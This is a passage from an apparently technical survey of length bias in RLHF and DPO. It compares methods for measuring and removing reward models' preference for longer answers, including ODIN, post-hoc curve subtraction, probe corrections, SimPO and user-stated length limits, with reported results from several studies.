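Removing the easy pairs didn't solve the problem. The researchers retrained on the middle half of the data, leaving out the pairs with the most extreme gaps. On WebGPT, the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, while accuracy dropped to 58.8%. On Stack, the correlation fell further, to 0.31, but accuracy also fell, from 70% to 59.5%.

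Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often was more effective, but only on one dataset. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was 52.6% accurate, barely above chance, so the researchers didn't use it for PPO. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

On Stack, balancing removed the correlation and left accuracy at 61.9%. The policy's answers then averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model and 257 for ordinary PPO, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's answers. This is the study's best evidence that RLHF could improve answers without lengthening them. It also shows that the judge would choose much shorter answers when they were better.

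For Stack, the researchers also added pairs in which an answer to the prompt counted as better than an answer to a different prompt, to teach the reward model relevance over style. The resulting policy won 58% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, though its answers were no shorter, averaging 256 tokens. On WebGPT, the same method halved the reward model's correlation with length, to 0.35, without lowering its accuracy, but the policy only tied with ordinary PPO, at 49%.

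Later work confirms that balancing the data has drawbacks. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which balancing reduced the correlation between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Some researchers now leave the data unchanged and subtract an estimate of the length preference from the trained model's scores.

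The direction of the bias depends on what the labels measure. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length among answers to the same prompt. PPO with that reward didn't lengthen answers, perhaps because a short refusal is often harmless. The answers eventually became strange in other ways, so this reward model seems to have rewarded other shallow features.

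### Newer models and newer rewards

The 2023 experiments used small reward models trained on narrow datasets, and Singhal and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to larger proprietary systems. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, tested a much stronger open reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts per run, without a length or KL penalty. Some runs used the reward model, while others used verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the final answer matches a known solution.

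On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the median answer had 668 tokens before training. Training with the reward model on chat prompts raised the median to 729, and training with verifiable rewards lowered it to about 440. The chat-trained model's answers were thus about two-thirds longer than those from the runs on verifiable rewards. They were only 9% longer than the starting model's, compared with a 130% increase on WebGPT in 2023, but the starting model is a poor baseline because it had no instruction tuning and often failed to stop. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, a quarter of the starting model's answers reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

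The choice of prompts also had a large effect on answer length. When Yin and colleagues used the same reward model on maths problems, without a length penalty, the median AlpacaEval answer fell to 400 tokens, shorter than with verifiable rewards.

Length explained much less of the improvement than it had in 2023. The model trained on chat prompts won 68.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons against a fixed set of reference answers, and the model trained on maths with verifiable rewards won 30.8%. The benchmark's length correction lowered these win rates to 61.2% and 29.9%, which narrowed the gap from 38 points to about 31. Yin and colleagues didn't train a policy on length alone, so it is unknown how much of the remaining gap such a policy could close.

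Newer reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports overall correlations between score and length of 0.27 to 0.37 before any correction, although these aren't directly comparable with the within-prompt figures from 2023. Answers can also still grow quickly; plain GRPO doubled their length in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*.

Outputs can grow longer for reasons other than a reward model that favours length. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Its outputs lengthened rapidly during RLHF, but most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

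Rewards from a grading model can also lead to long answers. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on legal and financial questions. A second language model checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward depended on the points it earned. Average length grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, just under the cap of 5,000. By the end of training, the cap cut off 35% to 96% of answers, depending on the run.

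This happened with every grading model that Plesner and colleagues tried on these questions. The form of the reward could explain this even if the graders don't favour length. Extra text gives an answer more chances to satisfy a criterion, and it lowers the score only if it commits a fault that the list penalizes. Yin and colleagues' verifiable rewards gave no credit for extra text once the final answer was right, and answers in those runs became shorter. Scores on the legal and financial questions rose substantially, but Plesner and colleagues couldn't tell useful elaboration from padding. None of their runs had an effective KL penalty, so they couldn't tell whether one would have slowed the growth in length.

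## Estimating a reward model's length preference and removing it

The right size for a length penalty depends on the reward model and on the answers it scores. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of dozens of reward models. The penalty changed almost nothing for some models, because their scores varied on a much larger scale. It also had a larger effect on the study's AlpacaEval comparisons than on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, because the AlpacaEval answers differed more in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% of the AlpacaEval pairs.

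Several groups have instead tried to measure how strongly a reward model favours length and then remove that preference. The estimate can replace a guessed penalty, but someone still has to decide which feature to correct, what form to assume for its effect, and how much of the effect to remove.

### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two outputs, a quality score Q and a length score L. The two scores share one network and differ only in its last layer. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

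- −log σ(Q(chosen) + L(chosen) − Q(rejected) − L(rejected)), which is the usual loss applied to the two scores added together
- |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length
- |W_Q · W_L|, where W_Q and W_L are the weights that produce the two scores

The correlation terms push Q towards zero correlation with length and L towards a strong correlation with it. The last term pushes the two sets of weights towards right angles, so that the two scores depend on different features. After training, the developer discards L and uses only Q as the reward.

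Chen and colleagues trained the model on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. On test data, Q had a correlation of −0.03 with length and picked the labellers' choice in 69.2% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. The labellers had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Accuracy still differed greatly according to which answer they chose:

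| Reward model | Accuracy when labellers chose the longer answer | Accuracy when labellers chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN's quality score | 82.4% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that Q still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. A likely reason is that the researchers calculated the correlation separately for the chosen and the rejected answers in each batch. Each calculation therefore mostly compared answers to different prompts, so it had little direct effect on how Q ranks a long and a short answer to the same prompt.

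Q was nevertheless a better training signal. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with each reward model, using PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the starting model's. They plotted the results against average length so that a policy couldn't look better just by writing more. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on Q beat the best ones trained on the ordinary reward. This held even though the researchers had used more computing power on the ordinary reward, trying length penalties and reward caps. Eight college students who compared policies of similar average length also preferred those trained on Q.

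ODIN needs no per-token length penalty during reinforcement learning, but the researchers still chose the token count as the feature, a linear measure of its effect, and zero as the target. They also weighted every term in the loss equally, which they found worked reasonably well without much tuning.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bias that depends only on length. They also assume that quality is unrelated to length on average, so any trend in the scores as answers get longer must be bias.

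To estimate the bias at a given length, they take the scored answers closest to that length and fit a straight line through their scores. An answer whose length differs by d gets a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where D is the distance to the edge of the group, so the closest answers count most. The line's value at the given length is the estimate. Doing this at every length produces a smooth curve, and the researchers refit it several times with less weight on answers that lie far from it. They then calculate

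corrected score = score − γ × curve(length)

where γ is the strength of the correction, normally 1. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on a single processor.

Suppose 100-token answers score 1.0 on average and 300-token answers score 2.0, and the reward model compares one answer of each length.

| Answer | Score | Curve at that length | Corrected with γ = 1 | Corrected with γ = 0.5 |
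|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 300 tokens | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The long answer originally scores 0.7 higher than the short one. At full strength (γ = 1), the short answer scores higher because it is further above the average for its length. At half strength (γ = 0.5), the long answer still scores higher, and the order changes only when γ passes 0.7. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of γ as well as on the curve estimated from the data.

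Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models and reported an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench. To get that gain, they first subtracted the hand-set 0.001 points per character and then fitted the curve. Fitting the curve alone gained between 2.68 and 2.96 points, depending on how wide a range of lengths each line covered.

RewardBench also suits this correction. The shorter answer is the right one in 60% of its pairs, so a preference for length hurts accuracy there. On a benchmark where longer answers usually win, the same correction could lower accuracy. The researchers got their best average result with γ at 1.4, which more than removes the length preference and makes reward models prefer shorter answers. Their assumption that quality and length are unrelated therefore doesn't hold on the benchmark they tested on.

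*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested the correction on RM-Bench, another benchmark of answer pairs. In its easy pairs the better answer has the more elaborate style, such as greater length or more formatting, and in its hard pairs the worse answer does. With the reward model FsfairX, the correction lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6% and raised it on hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1%, while overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The correction replaced a preference for the more elaborate style with a preference for the plainer one. The same settings worked much better with GRM, a smaller reward model. Accuracy on the two kinds of pairs was almost equal, at 69.5% and 67.0%, and overall accuracy rose by about a point.

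Correcting the scores also changed the models trained on them. Huang and colleagues used FsfairX to rank answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained that model on the best and worst answer to each prompt. Increasing γ from 0 to 1 shortened the average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 51.4%. This rate estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length.

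The method works for any feature that a program can count. Applying it to markdown formatting, such as lists, instead of length raised RewardBench scores by an average of 1.86 points.

### Learning the shape of the curve

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes a way to train a reward model alongside a second network that learns how reward varies with length. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model and let it develop a length bias. They then train a small network to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. Finally, they continue training the reward model, adding a term that penalizes any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps so that the small network can track the bias as it changes.

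In the learned curve, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would fit this reward model badly because it would subtract as much for the 400th token as for the 40th, although only the 40th had raised the score.

The researchers compared four reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. Labellers had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs.

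| Method | Overall accuracy | Labellers chose the longer answer | Labellers chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Bias fitting came closest to equal accuracy on the two groups. The figures imply that the uncorrected model scored the longer answer higher in about 65% of pairs. Although the training term was meant to remove any relation with length, the corrected model still scored the longer answer higher in about 57% of pairs, close to the labellers' 58%.

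When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of eight samples, bias fitting raised the length-controlled win rate against the starting model from 68.3% to 72.6% and shortened the average answer from 148 tokens to 125. ODIN's picks averaged 115 tokens, with a win rate of 71.4%. The experiment used only short chat answers, so the flattening at 100 tokens may not carry over to reward models that score much longer text.

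Here the data determine both the shape and the slope of the curve. The researchers still chose length as the only input and weighted the usual training loss and the correlation term equally.

### Why removing the overall trend can create a new bias

All three methods measure how reward varies with length across answers to many prompts. Best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, and the relation between length and reward can differ there. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, one prompt asks for a simple fact and the other for a detailed plan.

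| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score | Line fitted to all four answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 100 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Fact | 200 | 1.2 | 1.62 | −0.42 |
| Plan | 300 | 2.8 | 2.38 | 0.42 |
| Plan | 400 | 3.0 | 3.14 | −0.14 |

For either prompt, an extra 100 tokens adds 0.2 to the score. But the line through all four answers rises by 0.76 per 100 tokens, mainly because the reward model gives higher scores to answers about the plan, which are also longer. Subtracting the line brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero, but it overcorrects within each prompt. An extra 100 tokens now lowers the score by 0.56, so the new preference for short answers is almost three times as strong as the old preference for long ones.

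The higher scores for the plan didn't need correcting, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which one is best. Subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the line would have given the right figure of 0.2.

Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of error when they re-tested the correction from Huang and colleagues in 2026. They used one older reward model, built on DeBERTa, and four newer ones, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, they generated 64 answers with a small Llama model and let each reward model pick the best. The correction appeared to work when they pooled all the answers, since the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the results were different:

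| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After subtracting the curve | After the probe correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |
| Allen, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |

After the correction, all four newer models preferred shorter answers, although the Allen model had already done so before. In three of the four, this preference was stronger than the original bias.

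On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the error went the other way. The four newer models had almost no length preference among answers to the same problem (correlations between −0.02 and +0.03), but after the correction they preferred longer answers (+0.07 to +0.15). This could happen if harder problems produced longer answers with lower scores. The overall line would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would add reward for length.

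In most cases, the correction changed the quality of the selected answers only slightly. In length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, answers picked after the correction won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time against those picked before it. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because the Allen model dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues kept γ at 1 for every reward model, as Huang and colleagues had in their main tests, so a weaker correction might have done less harm.

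The table's last column shows a rival correction, which removes a direction from the reward model's internal activations. Three of the people who ran the re-test helped develop it. Its developers estimated the direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, which gave the method an advantage on a within-prompt measure. It reduced the correlation in all five models, and the answers it picked won more often for four of them. For the Allen model, they won only 46.2% of comparisons, the worst result of either method on AlpacaEval.

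### How much of the preference is justified

A more basic problem is that subtracting a fitted length curve removes credit for useful content as well as padding, even if the correction works perfectly within each prompt. The curve doesn't distinguish between the two, and neither does the length adjustment that Stiennon and colleagues made to their results.

The steep rise up to 100 tokens in the curve from the bias-fitting experiment might be the reward model's worst bias. It might also occur because most questions take a few sentences to answer and further text adds little. Both explanations predict the same curve, but if the second is right, a correction would do the most damage to short answers that needed one more sentence.

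Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that at least part of the length preference is justified. In a 2025 study, Hu and colleagues found that reward scores rose with length when the added words carried information. Bu and colleagues found that a two-output reward model had the same drawbacks as balancing the training data, including more failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

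Zero is also an arbitrary target. Labellers chose the longer answer in 66% of the OpenAssistant test pairs and 58% of the pairs in the bias-fitting experiment, while the longer answer is right in only about 40% of RewardBench pairs. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to length would match none of these datasets. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, for example if every prompt asks for a concise answer. They suggest adjusting γ when the user knows how length should relate to quality, but the user then has to judge how strong the correction should be.

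### Pairs that differ mainly in length

One way to answer this objection is to change an answer's length while keeping its content fixed. If a reward model scores the two versions differently, the difference can't come from one being right and the other wrong. Such pairs are called counterfactual pairs because they show what the score would have been if the same answer had been longer or shorter.

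*One Bias After Another* applies this idea to GSM8K problems. For each problem, the researchers collected a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had a language model rewrite the correct solution into a longer version, averaging 477 words. They required the reward model to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was concise or verbose, but not to ignore length altogether.

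| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Allen, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older DeBERTa model has the usual bias toward long answers. It can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually picks the correct solution when that solution is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias and reject many correct solutions because they are verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and *One Bias After Another* attributes the reversal to that effort.

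To make the correction, the researchers average the reward model's last-layer activations separately over the verbose and concise solutions in the same pairs. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents verbosity. Before the model scores an answer, they remove the part of the answer's activation that lies along this direction. The data determine both the direction and the strength of the correction, which can raise or lower the scores of long answers depending on which way the model is biased.

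For the newer models, the correction narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions and left accuracy on the concise ones almost unchanged. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to about chance because it had relied only on length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The pairs don't fully answer the objection, because the rewrite instructions asked for more explanation, fuller detail at each step and additional context, so the two versions differ in more than length. A student might reasonably prefer the longer one. In maths problems, the correct answer at least stays the same in both versions. For advice or an essay, someone has to decide which added sentences are padding, and the correction depends on that decision. The direction also varies with the type of text, and for open-ended prompts the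 researchers estimated a new one from AlpacaEval answers rather than reusing the one from maths.

### Which reward models still favour longer answers

The direction of the length bias in current reward models depends on which answers are compared. Among answers to the same open-ended prompt, the three Skywork models still score longer ones slightly higher. Their within-prompt correlations are 0.07 to 0.13, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023, though on different prompts and answers. The Allen model scores shorter answers to the same prompt slightly higher. When a correct but wordy maths solution is compared with a wrong one, all four models penalize the extra length.

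Pooling answers to different prompts can hide a reward model's bias against long correct answers. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, the Allen model's scores have a correlation of +0.37 with length. A developer who saw only that figure would probably add a length penalty to a model that already marks such answers down. The probe correction made the model fairer to verbose solutions even though it raised the correlation to +0.44.

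A preference for elaborate style also persists in some larger models. Shinoda and colleagues tested INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the highest score on RewardBench in December 2025. It chose the better answer in 92.8% of RM-Bench's easy pairs, but in only 52.4% of the hard ones, where the worse answer has the more appealing style. These pairs vary formatting as well as length, so the gap doesn't measure length bias alone.

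Shinoda and colleagues' own method tries to correct five features at once: length in characters, number of paragraphs, overlap with the words of the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they find the neurons in the reward model whose activity follows it most closely. Whenever the model scores an answer, they replace those neurons' values with typical ones, as if every answer had the same length and formatting. This changes less than 2% of the neurons. They chose how many neurons to change for each feature by trying 100 combinations on a sample of RewardBench pairs, so the benchmark's bias toward short answers may have influenced the strength of the correction.

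The researchers emphasize that their method avoids the loss of accuracy on easy pairs that other corrections cause. With FsfairX, that may be because the method changed so few neurons. Accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs rose from 88.4% to 89.0%, but accuracy on the hard pairs, where a successful correction should help most, fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. With GRM, the method changed about ten times as many neurons, and accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6%.

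The results were better when they used the corrected reward models to choose training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With GRM, the neuron method raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%, while the average answer stayed at about 2,200 characters. A plain penalty of 0.001 points per character raised it further, to 44.5%, with answers averaging 1,571 characters. But the penalty lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%, whereas the neuron method raised it to 50.1%.

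## Length terms in direct preference optimization, and length set by the user

Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so there are no reward scores to correct. Answers grow longer under DPO too, and developers have responded by changing the training loss, filtering the pairs, and teaching models to keep to a length the user states.

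### Training on comparisons alone

DPO starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy. Solving it for the reward gives

r = β × L + β × log Z

where L is the log of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Z, the scaling factor in that formula, is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting the difference into the usual reward-model loss gives

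loss = −log σ(β × L(chosen) − β × L(rejected))

The policy now takes the place of the reward model, with β × L as an implicit reward. Training uses a fixed set of pairs and generates no new answers. In the earlier example of a 100-token and a 300-token answer, the labellers' votes correspond to a reward gap of 0.6. With β at 0.5, the loss is lowest when L is 1.2 higher for the long answer, which gives that answer the same 77% share as before.

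*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that versions of Tülu 2, a family of open models, generally wrote longer answers when trained with DPO than without it. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using two sets of human comparisons. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. Yet the DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, and lower values of β produced longer answers.

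To find the cause, Park and colleagues compared the implicit reward with length. They found little or no relation on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained policy wrote. They concluded that DPO, like a policy trained against a reward model, exploits errors on text unlike its training data. Part of the relation probably comes from how the implicit reward is calculated, though. A policy tends to give its own answers higher probability than the starting model does, and the implicit reward sums this advantage over every token, so it would grow with length even if the policy had learned nothing about length.

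### A price per token inside the loss

Park and colleagues put a length penalty into DPO by going back to the goal. They replaced the reward r with r − α × length, where α is the price of one token, and kept the KL penalty. The optimal policy then multiplies each starting probability by exp((r − α × length) / β). Solving for r as before gives

r = β × L + β × log Z + α × length

The labellers still vote according to r, so this whole expression goes into the loss. Z cancels again, but the two lengths usually differ and leave a term behind:

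loss = −log σ(β × L(chosen) − β × L(rejected) + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

The length term has a plus sign, even though it acts as a penalty, because it accounts for part of a longer answer's win and so leaves less for the policy to learn. At the start of training, when L is zero for both answers, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. With α at 0.01, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.27, and one whose winner is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73. With the earlier example's penalty of 0.4 points per 100 tokens, the long answer's share falls to 40%, as it did when the developer subtracted the penalty from a reward model's score.

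For their main experiment, Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, at several values of α and β. They sampled 256 answers from each policy and had GPT-4 compare them with the preferred answers in the dataset. At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was significant. The gains were larger when policies had similar average lengths. Penalized policies with a low β then won close to 20% more often on dialogue, and close to 15% more often on summaries, than unpenalized ones with β at 0.5.

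Those gains come partly from a lower β, which let the penalized policies move further from the starting model. The penalty let the researchers loosen the KL constraint without making answers longer, which is useful but doesn't show that shorter answers were better. A second run supports their view that length interferes with learning other things. With β at 0.1 on dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the answer length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and its win rate never improved after that. The penalized policy kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

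The researchers used large length penalties in places, including α values of 0.2 and 0.5 for the summaries' win rates. Since α is in log-odds per token, at 0.5 a summary ten tokens longer would have to win more than 99% of comparisons to offset the penalty.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested the same penalty on newer models, using comparisons from 227 identified annotators. Ordinary DPO added 96 tokens to the answers of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 68 to those of Llama 3.1 8B. With α at 0.005, the penalty removed 77% of this growth for Qwen and 89% for Llama, but it seems to have overcorrected. The implicit reward predicted the annotators' votes less well on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a new preference for short answers. With α at 0.02, answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half the starting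 model's length.

More comparisons wouldn't reveal the right α. Ferrara and colleagues prove a version of this for a model in which each annotator adds a personal bonus to answers with some feature, such as being long. Raising every annotator's bonus by the same amount and lowering the true reward for long answers by that amount leaves every predicted vote unchanged. The votes can therefore show that one annotator likes length more than another, but not whether their shared liking is a bias or a sound judgement.

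### Dividing by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the implicit reward instead of adding a penalty. They dropped the starting model from the loss and used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens:

r = (β / length) × log(probability of the answer under the policy)

SimPO bases the reward on an answer's average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a margin γ. The SimPO paper argues that a sum of log-probabilities falls with every token, so when the chosen answer is longer, training has to inflate the probability of long text to rank it higher. Averaging also brings the reward closer to the quantity that guides generation.

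Without the division by length, the method wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% with one Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% with another. With the division, it beat both ordinary DPO and the version with Park and colleagues' penalty in all four settings:

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with length penalty | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
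| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

The penalty had only a small advantage over DPO here, and it did worse than DPO in one setting. Both averaging and the margin contributed to SimPO's advantage. Averaging doesn't necessarily make answers short, and SimPO's were up to 26% longer than DPO's on this benchmark. Averaging removes one incentive to write more, but it doesn't penalize extra tokens.

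Developers can also keep DPO's starting model and divide L by length. If training makes every token of two answers 1% more likely, L rises by about 1 for a 100-token answer and 3 for a 300-token one, so ordinary DPO gives the longer answer three times as much additional implicit reward. Dividing by length makes the two gains equal. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small open model, gives this reason for using the method and sets β to 5. That is equivalent to a β of 0.05 on the undivided sum for a 100-token answer and about 0.017 for a 300-token one, so the division also holds long answers less tightly to the starting model.

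### What recent open recipes use

This hybrid has become more widely used than either original. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied it to eight open models, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used it to train an OLMo 2 model on its official preference data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used it for Qwen3.5-4B because a model could otherwise have learned to win 447 style comparisons "on length alone". Park and colleagues' penalty now seems to be used mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

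The Allen Institute for AI filtered the preference data for its Olmo 3 Instruct models by length. Most of the preference pairs either matched a large model's answer with a small model's or were labelled by a GPT judge. In both kinds of pair, the chosen answer tended to be longer, and in a fifth of each it was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs, keeping only those whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They tried several cutoffs and picked the final model by plotting performance against length and by reading answers themselves, which they call "vibe tests".

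The filter lowered scores on maths benchmarks, where longer answers help. The developers accepted this because their own readers almost always preferred the model with shorter answers. After the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model that had begun that stage with shorter answers performed better overall. The developers suspect it made better use of a fixed limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, but they didn't test that explanation separately. They chose the 100-token cutoff without a vote by annotators, relying on their own taste as much as on any measurement.

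### Letting the user state the length

These methods all assume that each request has a right length, which training should find. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) rejects that assumption, since a request for information about a tennis player could call for two sentences if the user is hearing the answer through a speaker, or several pages if the user is reading on a laptop. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, trained models to obey a limit in the prompt, worded as "Answer the following instruction using [number] words or less".

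The training data came from 3,200 ordinary comparisons, minus 223 pairs whose answers differed in length by less than 10 words. Each remaining pair produced two new pairs, each with a length limit in the prompt. Suppose the winner has 300 words and the loser 100. The first new prompt sets a limit of 310 words, which both answers meet, so the winner stays the same. The second sets a random limit between 100 and 300, say 180. The 300-word answer exceeds it and becomes the loser. If the original winner was the shorter answer, it wins under both limits.

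This produced 5,954 new pairs, which the researchers combined with the original ones for DPO. These rules favor shorter answers, which win about 68% of the new pairs, although longer answers had won most of the original ones.

To test the models, the researchers added limits to 802 AlpacaEval prompts, setting each limit to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Commercial models of the time often failed. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49% of prompts and Claude 3 Opus on 37%. Training on the new pairs reduced violations sharply in the models that had broken limits most often:

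| Starting model | Limits broken, ordinary DPO | Limits broken, with length instructions | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, with length instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

The win rates probably overstate the quality of the answers, because any answer over the limit lost automatically. Among answers that met the limit, the first model won about 13.5% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and 14.6% after the new training. The third model's figures are almost identical, at about 12%, so the training mostly taught the models to comply with the limit.

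On prompts without a length limit, the length-controlled win rate rose by 0.2 to 2.3 points for three of the four models but fell from 23.3% to 20.5% for the Llama 2 chat model.

The study also tried Park and colleagues' penalty on the Llama 2 base model, where the stronger setting reduced violations from 65.8% to 45.0%. The researchers say they had to reverse the sign of the length term. By the derivation above, that would reward length, yet the model's answers became shorter, so their code may have defined the term differently. A penalty can lower average length, but it doesn't teach a model to follow a specific limit. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth, the models trained with ordinary DPO and with the penalty violated almost all of them, while the model trained on length instructions violated fewer than 10%.

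### One price for every request, or a default nobody stated

A single α, like any fixed penalty per token, applies the same trade-off between length and content to every request. A limit stated by the user works more like the fixed score of −1 in OpenAI's 2019 experiments. Length isn't penalized up to the limit, and past it no improvement in content can make up for the excess. Here, though, the user sets the limit for each request. The developers still decided how strictly to enforce it, since their rule for building pairs overrode the original annotators' choice whenever the preferred answer was too long.

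Most requests don't mention length, and the instruction method sets no target for those. In the Meta study, answers to prompts without a limit averaged between 158 and 285 words across the four models, within about 30 words of what ordinary DPO produced. The default length still came from the starting model and the original comparisons.

Commercial developers also set that default in other ways. The same study quotes an instruction that Anthropic gave Claude 3, to "give concise responses to very simple questions" and thorough ones to harder questions. This lets length vary with the request but leaves the model to judge which questions are simple. OpenAI added a verbosity setting for developers when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its three levels (low, medium and high) control how long and detailed answers tend to be, without fixing a word count. If a developer doesn't choose a level, the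 model uses medium, and OpenAI decides how long a medium answer is.

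## Length-controlled AlpacaEval and style control on leaderboards

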